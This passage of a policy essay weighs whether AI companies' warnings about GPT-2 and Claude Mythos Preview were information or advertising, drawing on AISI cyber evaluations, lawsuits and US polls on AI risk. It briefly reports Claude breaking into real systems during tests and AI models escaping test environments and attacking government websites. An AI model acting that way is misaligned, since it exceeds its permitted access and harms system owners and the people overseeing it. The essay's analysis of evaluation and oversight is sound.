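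Dean Ball, the former Trump administration adviser, sees SB 53's flexibility as arguably a strength, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to define the best standards. Anthropic's trouble with its threshold for automated research supports his view. The company revised the threshold twice in 2026, and a legislature that had written the first version into law would soon have needed to amend it.

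Gallagher agrees that politicians should not write the technical standards, but objects to leaving them to the companies. She points to American accounting, where an expert non-profit body writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees it. A similar body for AI could update its standards without waiting for legislators, and a company could not lower them by editing its own policy. But the body would have to draw on the same small pool of independent experts as every other outside check.

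## Whether company warnings are information or advertising

The public depended on companies for most of what it knew about the dangers of frontier models, so many people suspected that the companies' warnings were advertising. This suspicion is a good reason to look for other evidence, but it does not show that a particular warning is false.

### The sceptic's argument

The case for discounting such warnings has three premises:

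1. A company that calls its model dangerous is also telling people that the model is powerful.
2. The company gains from this.
3. People should discount a claim when the speaker gains from making it.

The first premise holds best for warnings about a model's skills. Anthropic described Mythos Preview's strength in cybersecurity as "a direct result" of its broader ability to understand and modify software, so a customer who heard that the model could break into computers also learned that it was a very good programmer. The premise holds less well for warnings about faults, because a disclosure like Anthropic's that Claude had broken into real systems during tests was more likely to put customers off.

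Whether a company gains overall from a warning depends on how much it also loses. Withholding a model means losing sales, and frightening claims can attract regulators and lawsuits. Gary Marcus pointed out in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that Anthropic's valuation rose sharply after the announcement. But investors may have been responding to the model's abilities, which would have been valuable without any warning.

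The third premise is right, but people often infer too much from it. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model is dangerous. If companies warn about 90% of dangerous models and 45% of harmless ones, a warning should raise the observer's estimate to 46%. If they warn about every model, the estimate should stay at 30%. In neither case should a warning lower the estimate.

A statement can serve the speaker and still be true. Companies that sell smoke alarms profit from warning people about house fires, which are a real danger. A company's self-interest is a reason to trust its word less, but it matters much less once somebody else has tested the claim.

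### GPT-2 and media attention

OpenAI described withholding GPT-2 as an experiment, but much of the press coverage presented the model as too dangerous to release. According to CSET, the decision drew even more attention than the quality of the model's writing. Many machine-learning researchers suspected that OpenAI had withheld the model to get that attention.

OpenAI wanted attention because it hoped to start a debate about publication norms, which is different from advertising a product. It had no product to sell until 2020, though publicity could still help it attract staff and investors.

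OpenAI searched for misuse, including on forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements, and found people discussing it but little else. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) reported in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that these people showed little technical understanding, and that their discussions had declined by mid-May. The researchers believed that media attention after the announcement had prompted the discussions, which would mean that OpenAI's warning had given some people the idea of misusing the model.

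The decline is only weak evidence that the warning was exaggerated. Until May the public could download only the smallest version, so people may have lost interest because they could not get the larger ones. Public forums also reveal more about amateurs than about governments or organised criminals, whom OpenAI admitted it could hardly monitor. OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

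### The charge against Anthropic

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April 2026 also led to alarmed coverage. In the *New York Times*, Thomas Friedman put aside the war with Iran to write about a "stunning advance" in AI. The computer scientist Cal Newport cited the column as an example of the alarm in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*

Sam Altman of OpenAI called Anthropic's approach "clearly incredible marketing". Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that he compared it to threatening to drop a bomb on people and then offering to "sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million". Altman ran Anthropic's main rival, which is a reason to discount his claim too. He also said OpenAI would favour broader releases, but two months later it limited GPT-5.6 Sol to selected partners at the government's request.

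Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data, and had no rival model to sell. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) reported that Mythos had found just one vulnerability in curl. He concluded that the hype about the model was "primarily marketing" and saw no evidence that it found flaws better than earlier tools did.

Stenberg acknowledged that curl was only one program and that earlier tools had already found its easier bugs. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds Only One Curl Vulnerability* reports that many people in the industry thought the result showed how secure curl was. The result from a single well-tested program is a poor guide to how many flaws the model would find in other software.

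Other critics accepted part of the warning. In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, Marcus felt that "we were played", but thought the demonstration showed a need for better regulation and technical preparation. In *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the announcement "very much a PR play" and complained that reporters were repeating Anthropic's claims uncritically. But he thought that new models were better at cyberattacks, and that the people panicking were right about the problem even if nobody could predict the timing. Criticising the publicity is compatible with accepting the danger, because a company can publicise a real danger for selfish reasons.

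### What outsiders found

AISI tested Mythos Preview's abilities. The law firm Stephenson Harwood pointed out that AISI's task was not to judge Anthropic's motives. AISI had tested AI models' cyber skills since 2023, so it could compare Mythos Preview with earlier models.

The first results appeared in the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. On expert-level exercises in finding and exploiting weaknesses, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. The institute also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in three of ten attempts, and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

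With only ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The simulated network also had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty for the model. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but AISI could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), reports later tests of a newer version of Mythos Preview. It completed the same attack in six of ten attempts, and a second simulation, which the first version had failed to complete, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the original attack in three of ten attempts, matching the first version of Mythos Preview. Both companies' models were well ahead of AISI's February estimate that the length of cyber tasks models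 could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. The jump in ability was therefore real, but Anthropic was not the only company to achieve it.

Anthropic had also claimed that Mythos Preview was far better than Opus 4.6 at turning known flaws into working attacks. In its tests on Firefox flaws that Mozilla had already fixed, Opus 4.6 produced a working attack only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) quoted these figures and checked a different claim himself. Anthropic had reported a 27-year-old bug in the operating system OpenBSD, and he found the recent fix in the public code, surrounded by lines about 27 years old. He thought that calling a model too dangerous to release was "a great way to build buzz", but expected that the caution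 was justified.

The evidence that Mythos Preview was uniquely good at *finding* flaws is weaker. Schneier noted that the security company Aisle had found the same vulnerabilities with older, cheaper models. Aisle gave those models the relevant sections of code, which made the search much easier, but it argued that they were cheap enough to run over entire programs. Mozilla, however, said it fixed more Firefox security bugs in April than in the previous 15 months combined, in an account included in the *'Claude Mythos AI' directory*, an online collection of links. Some of that increase may have come from Mozilla searching harder, whatever model it used.

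Schneier was more critical in June. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he wrote that almost none of the reported vulnerabilities had been patched and that Anthropic's refusal to release details was "a big problem". He said flatly that Mythos was no better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, but that claim was hard to establish without those details. Anthropic had a good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret, but it could have let an outside body check the totals and publish the result.

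### Four tests of a warning

The two cases suggest four questions to ask about any company's warning. Is it specific enough to be wrong? Can anyone outside the company check it? Does the company give up anything by issuing it? And does the company act as if it believed the warning?

| Test | GPT-2 (2019) | Mythos Preview (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | Partly: named types of misuse, but not how likely or serious they were | Mostly: named particular abilities and reported test results |
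| Checkable | Little at first; more once partners and then the public had the full model | Partly: AISI tested the model, but many details stayed secret |
| Costly | Slightly: criticism from researchers, but no lost sales | Somewhat: lost public sales, but gained publicity and business partners |
| Matched by conduct | Mostly: released larger versions as it found little misuse | Mostly: limited access, then sold a similar model with safeguards |

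The first two tests help show whether a warning is true, and the last two help show whether the company is sincere. A sincere company can be wrong, as OpenAI may have been about GPT-2, and a company that only wants publicity can be right. Outside checks should therefore count for more than sacrifice. The warning about Mythos Preview does better than the one about GPT-2 mainly because AISI measured the danger and published the results.

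Marcus thought the conduct test counted against Anthropic because the company began selling a Mythos-class model to the public only two months after calling Mythos too dangerous to release. But Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to release such models once it had suitable safeguards, and the public version had them. Selling the same model without those safeguards would have contradicted the warning.

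Individuals who warn about AI can give up much more than companies do. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from the AI industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to Public Citizen, an American consumer group. The resignation is good evidence that Coxon was sincere. It is weaker evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, though someone who has worked at both companies may know things that outsiders do not.

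### The extinction statement of 2023

The best-known warning from company leaders was about AI in general rather than a particular model. In 2023 Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the non-profit Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

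The statement does badly on the four tests. It contained no probability, date or route to extinction, so nobody could show it to be wrong. The executives gave up little by signing, and their companies kept building more powerful models. They could reply that AI would be more dangerous if only less careful companies developed it, but they could use that argument to justify continuing at any level of risk.

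Advertising is still a poor explanation for the whole statement. Academics such as Yoshua Bengio, who had no chatbot to sell, signed it too. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* quotes a 2015 blog post, written five years before OpenAI sold its first product, in which Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Altman probably believed at least some of what he signed, though his belief is weak evidence that it was true.

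Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The request was more specific than the 2023 statement, but it didn't commit any company to slow down.

In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other companies warned of a "limited window" to prepare for widespread AI-enabled cyberattacks. Public Citizen's *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI ‘Warning’ Letter* accused them of fighting safeguards at the same time. The accusation was fairer to some signatories than to others. Google and OpenAI had opposed California's SB 1047, but OpenAI and Anthropic had supported compulsory audits in Illinois. The letter's claim about cyberattacks deserved checking even if the companies that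 signed it were hypocritical.

### When plaintiffs quote the warnings

On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and three other non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco to stop them from developing or deploying new advanced models. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the lawsuit relied partly on the companies' own warnings. Amodei had put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at one in four, and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, had said that AI could lead to "civilization destruction".

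The plaintiffs sued under California's Unfair Competition Law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists some of the practices they called unlawful, including developing superintelligence and building AI that improves itself. They also alleged a public nuisance, meaning harm to public health or to people's enjoyment of their property. They said they had diverted resources from other work to deal with the threat. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) quotes their objection to any industry having "the right to self-regulate" products this dangerous. By mid-November no court had ruled on these claims.

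In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, a Hawaii resident described an earlier attempt, a federal lawsuit to block OpenAI's products in the state, and quoted Altman's warnings in support.

The executives' words may help to show that the companies knew about a risk, but they are poor evidence of how large it is. Amodei's one-in-four figure is a personal estimate that nobody can test. The plaintiffs' better evidence was the incidents they described, in which AI models had escaped from test environments and attacked government websites.

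If such lawsuits succeed, warnings will cost companies more and so be stronger evidence of sincerity, but executives might give fewer of them. A court could reduce this problem by giving more weight to what a company did about a danger than to whether its leaders admitted it.

### When companies reassure people

Companies can also gain by telling the public that a product is safe. The Associated Press (2026) reported that Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026, alleging that they had aggressively marketed ChatGPT while concealing serious risks. The state accused OpenAI of suppressing internal safety warnings and deceiving users. The Florida Attorney General sued under the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices, and alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves and made children addicted.

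The two lawsuits concerned different dangers. The non-profits relied on dangers that company leaders had announced, and Florida on dangers that OpenAI had allegedly hidden. Talk of extinction suggests that a product is extraordinarily powerful, while a chatbot that encourages self-harm is a bad product. If the sceptic is right about companies' motives, companies should publicise the first kind of danger and play down the second. Florida's allegations fit that pattern, but Anthropic's disclosures about break-ins and gaps in its safeguards do not.

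People should therefore test reassurances as they test warnings. For example, when Anthropic told the public that AI was not yet doubling the pace of its research, it left out the doubt it had expressed in private. False reassurance can also do more damage than a needless warning. A needless warning may delay a useful product, but users who wrongly believe a product is safe may take no precautions.

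OpenAI later backed its words with a more costly step. In September, Florida asked the court to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards in place, according to Claims Journal. Pausing is expensive when competitors are racing to build frontier models, so this step does well on the cost test. It does less well on the second test because outsiders could not easily check what OpenAI was training.

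### False alarms

If people hear several warnings that seem to come to nothing, they may ignore a later one that is true. A successful warning, however, can look like a false alarm. Two months after the Mythos announcement, Marcus said that the world had not ended. But defenders had spent those months looking for flaws, and if their repairs prevented attacks, the public would have seen nothing happen.

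People who forget that precautions can make honest warnings look false may lose trust in a company too quickly. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a company's warnings are honest. Precautions make 30% of honest warnings look false afterwards, while 90% of promotional ones look false. One apparent false alarm should then lower the observer's estimate to 25%. An observer who ignores the effect of precautions and expects only 5% of honest warnings to look false would lower it to about 5%.

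Nobody appears to have measured whether false alarms from AI companies make people take later warnings less seriously. Researchers have studied false alarms in weather forecasting, but people can usually tell within the hour whether a tornado warning was right, while a warning about AI may concern something years away. An experiment could tell only some participants about GPT-2, then show everyone the same evidence about a new model and compare how seriously the two groups took it.

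Companies can make their warnings easier to judge without waiting for that research. When a company announces a danger, it could say what it expects to happen, by when, and what result would show it was wrong. It could also let an outside tester publish first, so that people hear about the danger from someone who is not selling the model.

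## What the public came to believe about AI risk

By autumn 2026 most Americans thought AI was developing too fast and wanted the law to require safety checks. It is much harder to tell how well they understood the technology, or how much companies' release decisions had influenced their views.

### Awareness, accuracy and trust

Public understanding of AI risk consists of awareness that a risk exists, accurate beliefs about what AI systems can do, and trust in the people who manage the risk.

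A release decision can move public awareness of AI's dangers, first-hand knowledge of a model and trust in its developer in different directions. If a company announces that its model is too dangerous to release, more people hear about the danger, but they have to take the company's word for what the model can do because they cannot try it. If the company releases a chatbot instead, millions of people can discover its everyday faults for themselves and may trust the company less as a result.

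More trust is not always better. Someone who stops trusting a company with weak safeguards has become better informed.

Most polls measure whether people feel concerned, rather than any of the three directly. A person can be concerned about losing a job without ever having heard that a model might help someone make a weapon.

### Concern before and after ChatGPT

Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, runs one of the longest series of comparable polls on AI. It asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives the results since 2021.

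| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The 2021 question was worded slightly differently, referring to "computer programs" and giving recognising speech or pictures as examples. The latest survey covered 3,488 adults and had a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points.

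The December 2022 survey began 12 days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and concern was almost the same as a year earlier. By the following August, concern had risen 14 points. During those eight months, ChatGPT spread, Microsoft and Google released their own chatbots, OpenAI released GPT-4, and company leaders signed the statement about extinction. The surveys cannot separate what people learned by using the products from what they read about them.

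Concern then barely changed for three years, although the models became far more capable. The wording of the question may be one reason, since a person who went from slightly to extremely concerned would give the same answer both times. However, the share who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026.

Other questions produced different trends, so whether the public appears to be growing more afraid of AI depends on which question pollsters ask. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share who thought AI did more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports a Quinnipiac University poll from March in which 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year. But *Americans want to feel in control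 of AI*, written by a pollster for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, reports that the share who said AI made them worried had fallen over three years to about four in ten.

There is more agreement about the pace of development. AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64% thought so, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% thought development was too slow. The margin of error was 2.9 points. Pew had found almost the same in February, when 63% of 5,119 adults said AI was advancing too quickly, according to Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*. The restricted releases of 2026 and the Hugging Face hack came between the two polls. (Pew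 let people answer "not sure", and 16% did, so the figures are not strictly comparable.)

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, a Quinnipiac University Poll published on 30 September 2026, found that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting autonomously.

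### Did the Mythos announcement change opinion?

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania happened to survey Americans shortly before and after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It interviewed 1,330 adults in February and March and 1,320 in June and July, and 1,241 people took part both times. The center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports how responses changed.

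| | Feb–March | June–July | Change in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the US will be negative | 41.9% | 39.5% | −2.4 (−7.2 to +2.4) |
| The government has regulated AI too little | 65.4% | 67.9% | +2.5 (−2.1 to +7.2) |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 48.9% | 60.6% | +11.8 (+6.9 to +16.6) |

The alarmed coverage of Mythos evidently did not cause a large, lasting rise in the harm people expected from AI, though the surveys could have missed a small rise or one that faded before June. People also did not report having heard more about AI than in the spring.

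Opposition to data centres rose sharply over the same months. People can see a data centre near their home and may worry that it will raise their electricity bills, whereas almost nobody could use Mythos. But data centres had also become an election issue, so the release of AI models may have contributed little to the rise.

Products, news, lawsuits and politics all changed between any polls taken before and after a release, so a change in opinion does not prove that the release caused it. An unchanged total may also hide two influences that cancelled each other out. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report that, around the time of the AP-NORC poll, leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown, President Trump was resisting one, and candidates were arguing about data centres.

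Party politics can move opinion by itself. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) compares confidence in the US government's ability to regulate AI effectively in 2024, under President Biden, and in February 2026, under President Trump. The share with little or no confidence fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats, although both groups had seen the same model releases.

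Researchers could better isolate the effect of an announcement if a large survey were already under way when it came. They could compare people who answered just before it with similar people who answered just after, when little else had changed. This would still measure only the immediate effect of the announcement and its coverage.

### Trust in companies and support for binding rules

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the people who run AI companies. In a May poll of 2,064 adults by CBS News (2026), 78% thought AI companies were trying to give themselves more power, but 71% thought they were also trying to make scientific and medical advances.

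Trust was low before the companies weakened their promises. In an August 2023 poll cited by Public Citizen (2026), 82% of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves. In a 2024 Pew survey, 59% of adults had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. The figure was the same in 2026, after two years in which companies published safety frameworks, tested models with governments and, in some cases, weakened their pledges to pause.

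Several polls included questions about binding rules. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, asked likely voters to choose between required and voluntary government review of the most capable models, and between government-led and company-led standards (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). Another advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, polled Republican voters on independent security testing (The Hill, *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing*, 2026). Quinnipiac asked whether the law should require companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

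| Poll, 2026 | Respondents | Binding option | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans for Responsible Innovation, May | Republican voters | Mandatory testing: 71% | Voluntary testing: 17%; no testing: 12% |
| AI Policy Institute, June | 1,007 likely voters | Required review: 65% | Voluntary review: 22% |
| AI Policy Institute, June | 1,007 likely voters | Government-led standards: 62% | Company-led standards: 24% |
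| Quinnipiac, September | Adults | Required standards: 86% | Opposed: 9% |

The level of support depends on the wording. In the AI Policy Institute's survey alone, support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight versions of the question, and was highest when the only alternative was no regulation. Advocacy groups choose their own questions, and the institute's respondents came from online panels that people had volunteered to join. But respondents still chose the binding option by a wide margin every time, including in the university's poll, so the wording is unlikely to explain the general preference.

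Many people were also suspicious of rules written by the industry. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a survey of 1,690 adults, 43% said such rules were designed mainly to benefit the companies, and 9% said they were designed mainly to protect the public.

People can want the government to regulate AI without trusting it to do so well, because they may prefer a poor regulator to none. Pew found that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and in the AP-NORC poll 39% said that neither party could be trusted to handle AI well.

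Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, asked 2,000 adults in spring 2025 whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI. The most common answer was "none of the above", ahead of international partnerships, partnerships between government and business, private firms and the US government. They interpret this answer as having no opinion. It could equally mean that respondents distrusted every option listed, which would be a greater problem for any future regulator.

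### Does talk of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Experiments can show what changes people's opinions because researchers randomly assign what each person reads. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) used experiments to test the common complaint that warnings of extinction draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation.

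Three online experiments in 2024 involved 10,800 participants, most of them in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Some people read five news headlines with short introductions about catastrophic risk. Others read five about present harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that style would not affect the results. Participants then rated various risks.

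Reading about AI catastrophe made people think AI was more capable of causing one. The effect was 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about present harms did not consistently fall, and participants in every group thought these harms more likely than catastrophe.

One contrary result came from the second experiment, in which people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 predictions across the three experiments, and about three would pass the usual 5% test by chance if the headlines had no effect. After they adjusted for this, the result narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.051), and it did not recur in the larger third experiment.

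The experiments are good evidence that talk of extinction does not immediately crowd out people's concern about other AI risks, but they are weaker evidence about the effects of years of repeated coverage. Participants could also rate every risk highly, whereas a legislature has limited time and may have to put one bill ahead of another, so talk of extinction could still distract lawmakers even if it does not distract the public.

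Attending an event about AI risk may change people's views more than less intensive exposure does. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people who attended a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among newcomers to the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Of the self-described experts, 20% lowered their estimate and nobody raised it. The study had no control group, and people who choose to attend such an event differ from the general public.

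People may also believe in a risk without acting on it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise them. Existential risk had the least potential in every demographic group. These results suggest that a company would probably fail to distract people from a chatbot's present harms by talking about extinction.

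None of these experiments varied who gave the warning, so they do not show whether people discount a warning from a company that sells AI. They also did not compare participants who were told that safety rules were voluntary with participants who were told they were binding. That comparison would be useful because a voluntary promise might reassure people as much as a law does while protecting them less.

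### What news coverage adds

Most people hear about unreleased models only through the news. Hoes and Gilardi cite a study of British headlines as evidence that alarmist coverage of AI often discusses existential risk. *The guarded engagement loop* points out that risks may stand out to readers even when coverage is neutral on average, because people give more weight to negative information and are more likely to click on negative headlines.

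The tone of AI coverage does not show how much of it companies start, because a story can be hostile to a company and still rely on that company for all its facts. The announcements of GPT-2 and Mythos Preview both set off waves of coverage, but they are conspicuous cases and do not show what share of AI news begins with a company announcement. In autumn 2026, much of the news came from lawsuits, hacks and election campaigns instead.

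To measure companies' influence, researchers could take a random sample of stories about AI risk and record what prompted each one, whether an outsider had tested its main claim, and whether the reporter quoted anyone independent. Such a study would matter most for stories about restricted models, which readers cannot check against their own experience.

### Can people learn from gradual release?

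OpenAI has argued that companies should release AI gradually, so that people and institutions can get used to each step instead of suddenly facing a very powerful system. OpenAI also profits from releasing products, but the argument could still be right. It holds only if people use the models, if using them makes people's beliefs about AI more accurate, and if the released models resemble the ones that matter for safety.

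Gottfried and colleagues report that the share of American adults who had used ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 44% in February 2026, although Pew changed the question slightly. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72% had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50% in November 2024.

Wider use of AI did not make the public as a whole more relaxed about it, but people can learn about a technology without coming to like it. Annenberg's summer survey shows how opinions differed according to people's use of AI in the previous month.

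| | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the US will be positive | 9% | 14% | 29% |
| AI's effect on the US will be negative | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| AI will be bad for privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |
| The government has regulated AI too little | 71% | 70% | 63% |

Heavy users of AI were more hopeful, though no less worried about privacy. They may have learned that AI is useful, or people who already liked AI may have used it more. Annenberg interviewed most of its respondents twice, so it could check whether those who started using AI between the surveys became more hopeful.

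Surveys differ on how concern about AI varies with age. Adults under 50 were about twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT, but Pew found that 48% of those under 30 expected AI to harm society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. The AI Policy Institute found the opposite, with concern rising from 41% among voters under 35 to 73% among those aged 65 and over. Annenberg and Gallup, like Pew, found young adults especially negative, so the institute's volunteer panel of likely voters looks like the exception.

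None of this shows whether users' beliefs are accurate. Gallup found that 70% of Americans called themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI in 2026, up from 64% in 2024, but people who feel knowledgeable can still be wrong. Respondents also rated AI worse than people at every task Gallup asked about in both 2023 and 2026, though the gap narrowed for driving, financial advice and medical advice. These ratings are hard to check for accuracy because they depend on which AI system and which people the respondent had in mind.

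Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in March 2026 a slight majority of respondents thought AI was developing faster than they had expected. Surprise is a rough measure, but it suggests that more than three years of public chatbots had not prepared most people for the pace, though they might have been even more surprised without them.

A better test would ask people about abilities that somebody has measured. For example, a pollster could ask whether any AI model had completed a simulated attack on a company's network without human help. AISI had published the answer by spring 2026. Comparing chatbot users with non-users would show whether using a chatbot helps people answer such questions.

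Using chatbots probably helps the public understand AI risk only a little, because people mostly see how they handle ordinary tasks. In Pew's February survey, the most common uses were searching for information (42% of adults) and tasks at work (38% of those with jobs). People learn from these uses that a chatbot is convenient and sometimes makes things up, but not whether it can break into a network. If a user asks it to try, the safeguards should block the request, so the public version of a model can seem less capable than it is.

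People learn even less about models they cannot use. No one could learn from using a public chatbot how Anthropic's and OpenAI's unreleased models behaved in internal tests, or what Anthropic had redacted from METR's findings.

The public learns most from gradual release when companies release their best models soon after building them. As the gap between internal and public models grows, people's own experience becomes a poorer guide to the risk, and they depend more on what companies and outside testers tell them. Releasing every model would close the gap but could give dangerous abilities to people who would misuse them. Publishing the results of outside tests on private models would inform people without that danger.
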